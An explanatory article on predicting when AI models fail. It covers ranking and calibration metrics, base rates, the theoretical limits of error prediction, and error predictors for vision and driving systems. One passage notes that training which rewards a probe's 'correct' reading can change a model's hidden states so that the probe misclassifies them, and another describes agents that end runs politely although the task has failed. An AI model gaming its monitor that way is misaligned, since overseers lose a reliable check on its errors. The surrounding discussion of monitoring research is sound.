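# Can an AI model predict when it is about to fail?

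## What predicting a failure means and how a prediction is scored

Failure prediction means estimating, before anyone has checked, whether an AI model's output will be wrong. The model may be an image classifier, a language model that answers questions, or an agent, which is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A failure predictor is anything that scores how likely one of the model's attempts is to fail or succeed. It can be a second network, a formula computed from the model's outputs, or the model itself when asked how likely it is to be right.

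Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed the problem for ordinary classifiers: given a trained network and a test example from outside its training data, can one predict whether the network will get that example wrong? Their worry was that classifiers often fail silently, with a wrong label and a high confidence score. (A confidence score is a number attached to an output, higher when the output is judged more likely to be correct.)

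### What counts as a failure, and when the prediction comes

A prediction of failure needs a definition of failure that someone can check afterwards. This is easy for image classification. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use a label that is 1 if the model's chosen class differs from the true class and 0 if the two match. Maths problems have a final answer to check against, and programming tasks usually have tests.

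It is harder to tell whether an agent has failed, because its transcript can look fine when the work is not done. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. They judged success by the final state of the database, so a run fails if the booking is wrong, even if the agent closes with a polite message. They call a run that misses its goal without an error or a crash a silent failure. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents acting in simulated rooms and breaks each task into conditions that the simulator can verify. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key counts as progress and dropping it on the way counts as regression. The agent's forecast is right only if its list of satisfied goals matches the true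 list exactly. The same run can pass one check and fail a stricter one, so a predictor's measured quality depends on the check used.

Predictions also differ in when they are made. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model gives before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives once an answer exists. Long tasks also allow predictions partway through. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates before, during and after a coding agent's attempt. Before the attempt, the predictor could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it received the agent's record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it received the finished patch.

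The timing of a prediction limits how it can be used. Before a run, a user can decline the task, choose a different model or set aside more computation. During the run, the user or system can stop it, call in a human or change the agent's strategy. After the model has produced an answer, the system can still abstain by withholding the answer or passing the case to someone else. Kaddour and colleagues envision a system that automatically accepts patches with a high estimated chance of success and sends the rest to human reviewers.

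These decisions do not all need the same information. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing a task is hard helps in deciding where to allocate computation, while stopping a run requires evidence that this particular run is going wrong. They cite failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks, and a failing run can use a lot of time and computation before its outcome is known.

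Researchers predict failures in several ways. Some train a separate network to predict a vision system's errors. Others turn a model's own probabilities into confidence scores, or sample several answers to one question and measure how well they agree. A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. Probes, which are small classifiers, use the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct, and monitors check an agent for signs of failure while it works.

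A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for the token, called a hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Naagarajan and Streif used, this list has 4,096 entries. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the agent acts, because every step of a run has such a point whatever the agent does next. Hidden states never appear in the output, so they could in principle contain information about a coming failure that the text lacks.

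### Ranking and calibration

Scores can be good in two separate ways. They can rank successes above failures, which is called ranking, or they can match the actual frequency of success, which is called calibration. For example, a predictor might score five attempts, giving 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the three that succeed and 0.7 and 0.3 to the two that fail.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here there are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the scores order five of them correctly. The exception is the success at 0.6, which sits below the failure at 0.7. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of successes above it against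 the share of failures above it, and the area underneath equals the pairwise chance, with ties counting half.)

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In the example the mean confidence is 0.66 and the success rate is 0.60, so the predictor is slightly overconfident overall. Comparing these averages is a coarse check, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others.

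Expected calibration error is a finer one. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. The result depends on the bins. With two equal bins the five attempts give an error of 0.06; with ten they give 0.34, because every attempt then has a bin to itself and a single attempt can only succeed or fail. The measure needs many cases, and comparing two published values makes sense only if the binning is similar.

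The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. For the five attempts it is

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.3^2}{5} = 0.158.$$

More than half of the total comes from the one failure at 0.7. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the predictor reports $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$, so a predictor does best on average by reporting the true chance. But the Brier score combines ranking and calibration, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that this makes the result harder to interpret when a user needs only one of them.

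Halving all five scores gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 for the successes and 0.35 and 0.15 for the failures. Their order does not change, so AUROC is still 5/6. But mean confidence drops to 0.33 while the success rate is still 0.60, and the Brier score worsens to 0.26. A predictor that gives all five attempts a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot tell failures from successes. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is still better than that of the halved scores.

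Kaddour and colleagues asked models to look for bugs in a patch before estimating the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex had been overconfident, and the bug hunt lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on broken ones (0.12). Expected calibration error improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC did not improve, going from 0.58 to 0.55. Rescaling the original estimates to fit the outcomes, with no bug hunt, cut the calibration error to 0.01.

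To decide when to abstain, a system only needs to rank cases by how likely it is to fail. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the system in the example answers only when its confidence is above 0.65, it answers three of the five attempts and gets one of the three wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1/3, compared with 2/5 if it never abstains. Other thresholds give different trade-offs between coverage and selective risk.

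| Answer only above | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 1/4 |
| no threshold | 100% | 2/5 |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose among such rows. One can fix the highest tolerable risk and answer as many cases as possible: with a limit of 10%, that means 40% coverage here. Or one can fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. A user who must answer at least 60% of cases does best by answering 80%, an oddity that comes from the misordered pair. (Researchers often condense the whole trade-off into one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve.)

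The halved scores would produce the same table, with each threshold halved. Jaeger and colleagues note that a user can pick the threshold on held-out data, using a rule such as "filter only 20% of cases", without treating the scores as probabilities.

Calibration matters when someone uses the score to decide whether an attempt is worth the risk of failure. Barkan and colleagues offered language models work contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. With a chance of success $p$, the expected profit is $p - (1-p)$, so a contract is worth taking when $p$ is above 0.5. Under this rule, the original scores for the five attempts lead to four accepted contracts, with three successes and one failure, for a profit of $2. The halved scores have the same AUROC, but they are all below 0.5, so they lead to no contracts and no profit.

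### Base rates and costs

AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, which makes it convenient for comparing predictors but also easy to misread. For example, a predictor that either raises an alarm or doesn't, and raises one on 80% of failures and 20% of successes, has an AUROC of exactly 0.8. Hendrycks and Gimpel label values from 0.8 to 0.9 "good", in a rough grading that they call debatable. Here is what this predictor does over 1,000 attempts.

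| | 50% of attempts fail | 2% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 20 |
| Alarms on failures | 400 | 16 |
| Alarms on successes | 100 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 20% | 92% |

The predictor is identical in both columns. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by four, the ratio of 80% to 20%. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only about 1 to 12. (A predictor with the same AUROC and a stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms and miss more failures, so the exact counts belong to this one.)

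Published results show the same sharp drop in the share of correct alarms when failures are rare. One detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested caught 63% of failed runs at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On their test data, where 87% of runs failed, 98% of its alarms were correct. They calculated that this share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that flag bad citations, reports that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. The share of correct alarms depends on the base rate, but the paper notes that the benchmark's ranking of the tools applies at any base rate.

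A failure predictor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier of handwritten digits that erred on 1.7% of test images, and its confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.97 for telling errors from correct answers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold moves, was 0.48 for detecting errors. Random scores would have given about 0.017, so the confidence scores were very informative, but alarms based on them were still far from dependable.

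A predictor can be useful even when 92% of its alarms are false, depending on how much a failure costs compared with a check. Suppose a human check always finds a failure and prevents the damage. When 2% of attempts fail, checking the 212 flagged attempts out of 1,000 catches 16 failures, or one for about every 13 checks. The 788 unflagged attempts contain only four more, or one for every 197 checks. So checking only the flagged attempts is the cheapest policy when a failure costs between 13 and 197 times as much as a check. It is cheaper to check nothing if a failure costs less than that, and to check everything if it costs more. When half of all attempts fail, the range is only 1.25 to 5. The predictor is therefore useful over a wider range of costs when failures are rare, even though most of its alarms are then false, provided that someone has time to check them.

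The choice of cases can also make a score misleading. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes a study by Kamran and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, over those made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluids. The model may have been partly detecting that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A monitor for a language model can similarly earn a high score by raising its alarm once the failure is already visible. Mixing easy and hard tasks can also inflate a predictor's score, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also report within-task AUROC, which compares only successful and failed attempts at the same task.

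### When the measurement stops holding

All of these numbers describe a predictor on the data, and for the model, on which someone measured it. Either can change.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was fitted on and the data it receives in use. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. Blurred photographs are a mild shift, and so are apes of a breed missing from the training set, since "ape" is still the right answer. A picture of a meerkat is a different kind of shift, because neither answer can be right. Shift can raise the failure rate, which changes the share of false alarms even if the predictor's ranking stays as accurate as before. It can also make the ranking less accurate, since the predictor may not have been fitted on such inputs. But an unusual input does not always lead to a failure. The classifier may label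 an unfamiliar ape correctly, which is why Jaeger and colleagues object to grading failure predictors on how well they detect outliers.

Optimization pressure is training that rewards a model for how a measurement, such as a confidence score or a probe, comes out. It can be deliberate and useful. Kaddour and colleagues mention work by Damani and colleagues that adds a reward for calibration to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns reward. The effect depends on what the reward measures. A reward based on the Brier score is highest, on average, when the model reports the true probability, while a reward for high confidence alone would push the scores up whether or not the answers improved. Similarly, if training rewards a model whenever a probe classifies its hidden states as "correct", the reward can rise because more answers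 are correct, or because the hidden states have changed in a way that makes the probe misclassify them.

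## What theory says about how well errors can be predicted

Suppose a yes/no classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A monitor, which here means a failure predictor that flags answers as probably wrong, flags 80 answers, of which 60 are errors. Reversing every flagged answer corrects those 60 errors but makes 20 correct answers wrong. That leaves 60 errors instead of 100, made up of the 40 the monitor missed and the 20 new ones. So the classifier and the monitor can be combined into a more accurate classifier.

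Reversing the answers a monitor flags improves accuracy whenever more than half of them are wrong. So if a classifier already makes the best possible use of the available information, no monitor with the same information can be right in more than half of its alarms, except by luck in a small sample.

A monitor below that limit can be very useful. Suppose the best possible classifier has a 2% chance of error on each of 800 easy cases and a 42% chance on each of 200 hard ones, which again makes about 100 errors. A monitor that flags the hard cases catches 84 of the errors, and its AUROC is about 0.86. But 116 of its 200 alarms are false, so reversing the flagged answers would raise the total to 132 errors. A human reviewer who can work out the right answer can still use the flags to decide which cases to check, as in the earlier example of rare failures.

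Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *CheXbreak*, tried reversal on ten leading models that read chest X-rays. They trained error predictors on the models' outputs and on clinical information such as the patient's age, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.88 over five diagnoses. Reversing the most suspect answers raised the F1 score, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are right with the share of sick patients found, by only 0.008 for one diagnosis and 0.003 for another. They also showed that reversal can make diagnoses worse even when the error predictor's AUROC is above 0.9, because a good ranking does not guarantee that most of the flagged answers are wrong. They suggest sending flagged cases to a radiologist.

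### More than two possible answers

With two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong is the same as knowing that the other is right. With ten, nine candidates remain. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates detecting an error from repairing it. Written out in full, the error rate after correction is

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\phi\,\rho$$

where $e_0$ is the error rate before correction, $r_d$ the share of errors that the monitor flags, and $r_p$ the share of flagged errors that the repair fixes. The second term is the harm: $\phi$ is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, and $\rho$ the share of those that the repair spoils.

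For reversal in a yes/no task, $r_p$ and $\rho$ are both 1, and the formula gives the 60 errors of the first example. If there are ten possible answers and the repair replaces each flagged answer with one of the other nine at random, it fixes only about 7 of the 60 flagged errors and spoils all 20 correct answers, so the total rises to about 113. With ten possible answers, random replacement reduces errors only when more than 90% of the flagged answers are wrong.

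The limit of one half therefore no longer applies. If the most likely of ten answers has a 30% chance of being correct given the evidence, the best possible classifier still chooses it, because every other answer is less likely. A monitor that flags that choice as an error is right 70% of the time.

Repair works much better when the correct answer is available. For molecular formulas, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* reports that 22% of the original claims were wrong, that the detector caught 82% of these errors and that repair fixed 97% of those caught. With these rates, the formula for remaining error predicts 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%. For formation energies, only 28% of one detector's alarms were right, so most of its repairs would have started from a correct claim.

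### Predicting the size of an error

The correction argument also has a version for models that give probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ implies that its own expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, studied when a separate predictor can estimate that error more accurately.

A model might give every case a 70% chance of "yes" when the true rate is 90% in half of the cases and 50% in the other half. This model is calibrated overall, and its own estimate of its squared error, 0.21, is right on average. But someone who can tell the two groups apart can predict an average squared error of 0.13 for the first group and 0.29 for the second. They could also replace the model's 70% with 90% and 50%, which would cut the mean squared error to 0.17.

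Gollakota and colleagues proved that this always happens. Their theorem uses multicalibration, which is calibration within every subgroup that a chosen set of tests can pick out, and not just on average. Let the advantage of an error predictor be the amount by which it beats the model's own estimate, measured in mean squared error. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(best advantage)} \;\le\; \text{multicalibration error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{(best advantage, slightly wider class)}}$$

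where the tests come from the error predictors themselves, and the wider class also contains blends of those predictors with the model's own estimate. The core of the proof, for squared error, is the identity

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p)$$

with $y$ equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The left side is the part of the error that the model did not expect. The right side is the mistake in the model's probability, times a known factor. Anything that predicts one therefore predicts the other, except at $p = 0.5$, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same equivalence to the right-or-wrong errors of a fixed classifier.

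The theorem also covers error predictors that read a network's internal layers. If a simple one clearly beats the model's own estimate, the model's output does not fully use the information in those layers, and someone could use the error predictor to improve that output. In experiments on two sets of banking data, the advantage of error predictors grew with the model's multicalibration error and was negligible for well-calibrated models.

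All of this assumes that the error predictor has no information that the model lacked. But a hospital, for example, may know a patient's history when the developer of its X-ray model did not. An error predictor that uses this history can have an advantage even over a model that made the best possible use of its own information, though the hospital could also use the history to improve the diagnosis.

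### From writing text to recognising valid text

A language model writing an answer chooses from a vast set of possible texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects generating text to yes/no classification. The paper divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$, and assumes that the training data contain only valid texts. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which is one kind of error.

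They then set a classification task, "Is it valid?". Half of the test texts come from the training distribution and the other half are errors, picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a text if it would write that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The result is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

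Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test texts that it misclassifies. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more possible errors than valid texts. The term $\delta$ compares the chance that a text written by the model is above the threshold with the chance that a text from the training distribution is.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Wrongly accepted errors are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. If the classifier rejects valid texts, a share of the training distribution lies at or below the $1/|E|$ threshold, and the share of the model's output there must match it to within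 $\delta$. Valid texts in that range make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the output in that range must be errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If $\delta$ were large, scaling up or down the probabilities of all texts above the threshold would improve the predictions, and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

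Birthdays are one example of how the inequality applies. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio term is about 0.5%. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, no classifier can tell the right date from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items seen once in a sample. The formal bound also subtracts a term for sample size, which is about 0.12 for a million training examples and 0.015 for a hundred million.

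The inequality implies that a model that rarely writes errors and has a small $\delta$ must be good at the classification task. If its error rate is 4% and the other two terms are 1% each, it misclassifies at most 3% of the test texts. But a model that is good at the task may still write errors often and fail to predict them, because the test contains random errors rather than the ones the model tends to make. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors and the model writes one of them 10% of the time. The classifier accepts that error as valid, since 10% is far above the threshold of 0.1%, but this adds only 0.05 percentage points to the misclassification rate.

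A model that fails the test may still be able to predict its errors. A system that keeps a list of the birthdays in its training data can flag every other date it produces, and if those dates are random guesses, 364 of 365 flags will be correct. The system can then abstain, even though it cannot find the right date. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a database that answers the questions it stores and returns "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. They attribute the guessing that remains after later training largely to how benchmarks grade answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model that does not hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated", meaning that its $\delta$ should be large, so that its writing no longer matches the training distribution.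 Its stated probabilities of being right could still be accurate.

### Estimating accuracy on unfamiliar data

Developers often have labelled data from training but only unlabelled data from the setting where people use the model. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, without further assumptions, this is not enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy in the new setting, even with perfect knowledge of the distributions of the labelled data and the new inputs.

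The proof starts with two possible rules for how the new inputs get their labels, both consistent with everything the developer has seen. A classifier could answer "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under the first rule than under the second, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. Its error rate would then be higher under the first rule. The developer has the same data in both cases, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly for both. Accuracy is therefore identifiable for every classifier only if the assumptions narrow the possibilities to one labelling rule.

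Two common assumptions make it possible to estimate a model's error rate on new inputs from its known errors. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same chance of each label, and every kind of new input also occurred in training. One can then reweight the known errors by how much more or less common each input has become. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but each label still produces the same kinds of input, so one reweights by label instead.

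The choice between them can matter a lot. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are sick, and 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy have a cough. A classifier that labels patients with a cough as sick and everyone else as healthy has an error rate of 20%. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 84%.

| Assumption | What changed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | More patients cough, but a cough is as good a sign of illness as before | 23% |
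| Label shift | More patients are sick, but the sick and the healthy cough as often as before | 12% |

The unlabelled data cannot show which estimate is right. Garg and colleagues proved this for a mixture of two bell curves, where no method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift.

Their theorem concerns average accuracy, but it also limits predictions about single cases. If a failure predictor's probabilities stayed calibrated after every shift, their average would give the model's error rate, and therefore its accuracy, which the theorem rules out. There is also no guarantee that the predictor will rank errors above correct answers. If two labelling rules give opposite labels to every new input in a yes/no task, the model's errors under one rule are its correct answers under the other, so a predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 under the first rule has an AUROC of 0.1 under the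 second.

Practical methods can still work on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of the original data above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they stress that it must fail on some shifts.

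### Detecting hallucinations with and without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that starts with a list of possible worlds, one of which is real. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onward.

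Such detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out which world is real, a problem known as language identification. It is simple to prove that identifying the real world is enough. Once the detector has done so, it checks more and more of the model's statements against that world, and if any are false, it finds one after finitely many checks.

For the other direction, suppose a working detector exists. We can then identify the real world by going through the candidates in order and discarding any that lacks a true statement already seen. This check never removes a candidate that contains all the truths plus some falsehoods, so we also run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually reports hallucinations for every candidate with these added falsehoods, and the first candidate to pass both checks is the real world.

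Identification from true statements alone is often impossible, even for simple lists. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world all of them are true, and in each of the others only those up to some limit are. Now test a model that produces every number. An adversary shows the detector only the number 1, over and over, until it reports hallucinations, as it must if 1 is the only truth. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reports hallucinations again, and so on forever. In the end every number has appeared, so every number is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector never stopped raising false alarms. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their result with a different list, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number. That example is mistaken, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world, but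 the theorem does not depend on it.)

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the detector receives every possible statement in turn, each labelled true or false, it only has to check whether the model produces any of the false ones. It raises an alarm only when it finds one that the model produces, and it eventually finds one if any exist. This method works for every countable list of worlds.

Both results are far from practice. The detector has unlimited time and computing power, and it judges only whether the model ever errs, not which answers are wrong. In the positive result, the labels eventually cover every statement, so the detector never has to generalise, and there is no limit on how many labels it may need. Even in practice, though, true statements alone may never show where the boundary between true and false lies. A detector without labelled errors needs some other assumption,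 for example that a model's false answers vary more between samples than its true ones.

### Missing knowledge and noise

The reason a model is uncertain also matters. Gollakota and colleagues describe the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from shortcomings in the model or its training data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task itself. A model should give a probability of 50% that a fair coin will land heads, and also 50% that the answer to an unfamiliar yes/no question is yes, if it has no evidence either way. Looking up the answer would eliminate errors on the factual question, but no amount of training data about coins would eliminate errors on the coin toss. A monitor that detects unfamiliar questions could flag the factual question but miss the coin toss, because coin tosses are familiar.

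Some errors occur because the model is too weak, even though the necessary information is available. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. On an equal mix of sentences about women and men, it is wrong at least half the time. A monitor that reads the whole sentence could catch all these errors and, since there are only two possible answers, correct them.

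Whether an error counts as noise also depends on what information the predictor has. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A monitor with access to only the question and the answer can't detect the misunderstanding, so for that monitor the error is noise. The model could still remove the uncertainty by asking which kind of phone the user meant.

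## Separate error predictors for vision and driving systems

Developers can collect labelled errors by running a trained model on inputs with known answers, then train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong. The first model doesn't change, so they can add the error predictor to an existing system. This design suits robots and cars, where a vision system passes its output straight to a planner and an undetected error can cause a crash.

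### A drone in a forest

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built an error predictor for a small drone that flew between trees using a single forward camera. The drone's vision system turned the camera images into a depth map. A planner used the map to score 78 possible 5-metre paths and chose one.

To train the predictor, the team needed to know how good each depth map was. Labelling hours of video by hand was impractical, so they mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, next to the drone's single camera. During data collection they ran two pipelines in parallel, one for each camera. Each pipeline sorted the candidate paths into those that would hit something and those that would not, and the team treated the stereo result as the truth. The training target for an image was the share of paths that the single-camera pipeline had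 sorted correctly, so an error in the depth map counted only if it changed how a path was sorted.

The predictor starts with a two-branch neural network. One branch receives a single video frame, and the other receives optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames. A shared layer merges the two into a list of features. A linear support vector machine then uses a learned weighted sum of the features to produce a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean the vision system is more likely to fail on the frame.

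The dataset had 60,000 images from summer and winter flights, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The team kept continuous stretches of video together when splitting the data, because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered an evasive manoeuvre. The drone moved sideways, up or down without rotating, for three seconds at a time, until the score improved. Sudden rotation and bad exposure both spoil the depth maps, so the team chose moves without rotation to give the camera a chance to take a better picture.

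On recorded images, the predictor picked out bad depth maps better than the depth estimator's own uncertainty did. It also worked with two other depth estimators. For an inaccurate one, the predictor still helped, even though the estimator's own uncertainty was barely better than chance. In tethered test flights at 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without a crash. It did better with the predictor than without it, especially among dense trees.

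The flights had no stereo reference, so nobody could check how many alarms were correct. Some came on overexposed images and during sharp rotations, where alarms are wanted, and others came over open ground, which was not in the predictor's training data. The comparison also changed both the alarms and the manoeuvres, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from accurate prediction.

### Raw inputs, outputs and internal features

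Daftry and colleagues' predictor uses only the camera images, so it can raise an alarm before the vision system has run. *MetaErr* (2026) applies the same approach to other tasks. Its second model receives an image and estimates the size of the first model's error on it.

A coarse description of the input may not be enough to predict a vision system's errors. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained monitors to predict when an object detector would miss an object, using only the weather, road type, time of day and image-quality measures such as brightness and blur. Two standard classifiers did about as well as random alarms. The team's own monitor, which uses readable if-then rules, raised few false alarms but caught few errors. It correctly flagged a missed object in under 2% of frames and failed to flag one in about 40%.

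A second model can instead judge the first model's output. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, did this for networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A segment is a connected patch of pixels with the same label. Their meta-classifier is trained to estimate whether a segment overlaps at all with a real object of its class. If it doesn't, the network has marked an object where there is none, and the segment's intersection over union (IoU) is zero. IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together.

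The network gives each pixel a probability for every class. Rottmann and colleagues used these probabilities to compute the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. They averaged both measures over each segment, with separate averages for the interior and the boundary, because predictions at an edge are usually uncertain anyway. They then used logistic regression to combine these averages with the segment's size and mean class probabilities.

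On 500 street scenes, the stronger of two networks produced 45,194 segments, of which 11,331 were false. The meta-classifier reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.779 for entropy alone. It caught 6,851 of the false segments and missed 4,480. Its accuracy of 82% implies that it also flagged about 3,700 real objects, so roughly 65% of its alarms were correct. Discarding every flagged segment would therefore remove more false segments than real ones, but losing a real pedestrian is usually worse than keeping an imaginary one. A variant that predicts each segment's IoU explained 75% of the variation in IoU, compared with 49% for entropy alone.

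This method judges only the segments that the network produces, so it cannot flag a pedestrian the network has missed. *MetaFusion* (2019) partly addresses this by adjusting the network's probabilities so that it predicts rare classes more often. The adjustment yields more real objects but also more false ones, so a meta-classifier then decides which of the extra segments to discard.

The third option is to use the first model's internal features, the activations computed between input and output. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues attached a small network called ConfidNet to the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. The usual confidence score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, which tends to be high even when the answer is wrong. ConfidNet instead learns to predict the probability that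 the classifier gives to the true class.

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.65 and "dog" 0.35. The usual score is 0.65 whichever animal is in the picture. The target is 0.65 if it is a cat and 0.35 if it is a dog. If the true class has a probability above one half, no other class can have a higher one, so the answer is right. With $K$ classes, the largest probability is at least $1/K$, so if the true class has less than that, the answer is wrong. Between $1/K$ and one half, the answer can be right or wrong.

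The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet estimates the probability the classifier gives to that class from the features, and the guarantees do not extend to these estimates. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the actual probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors rose from 0.454 with the usual score to 0.499, and AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921. The precision-recall area rose much more, from 0.377 to 0.574, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

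### Detectors that miss people

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. If it misses a person, there may be no box to score. Several monitors from 2026 use the detector's internal features to predict whether it has missed an object anywhere in the frame.

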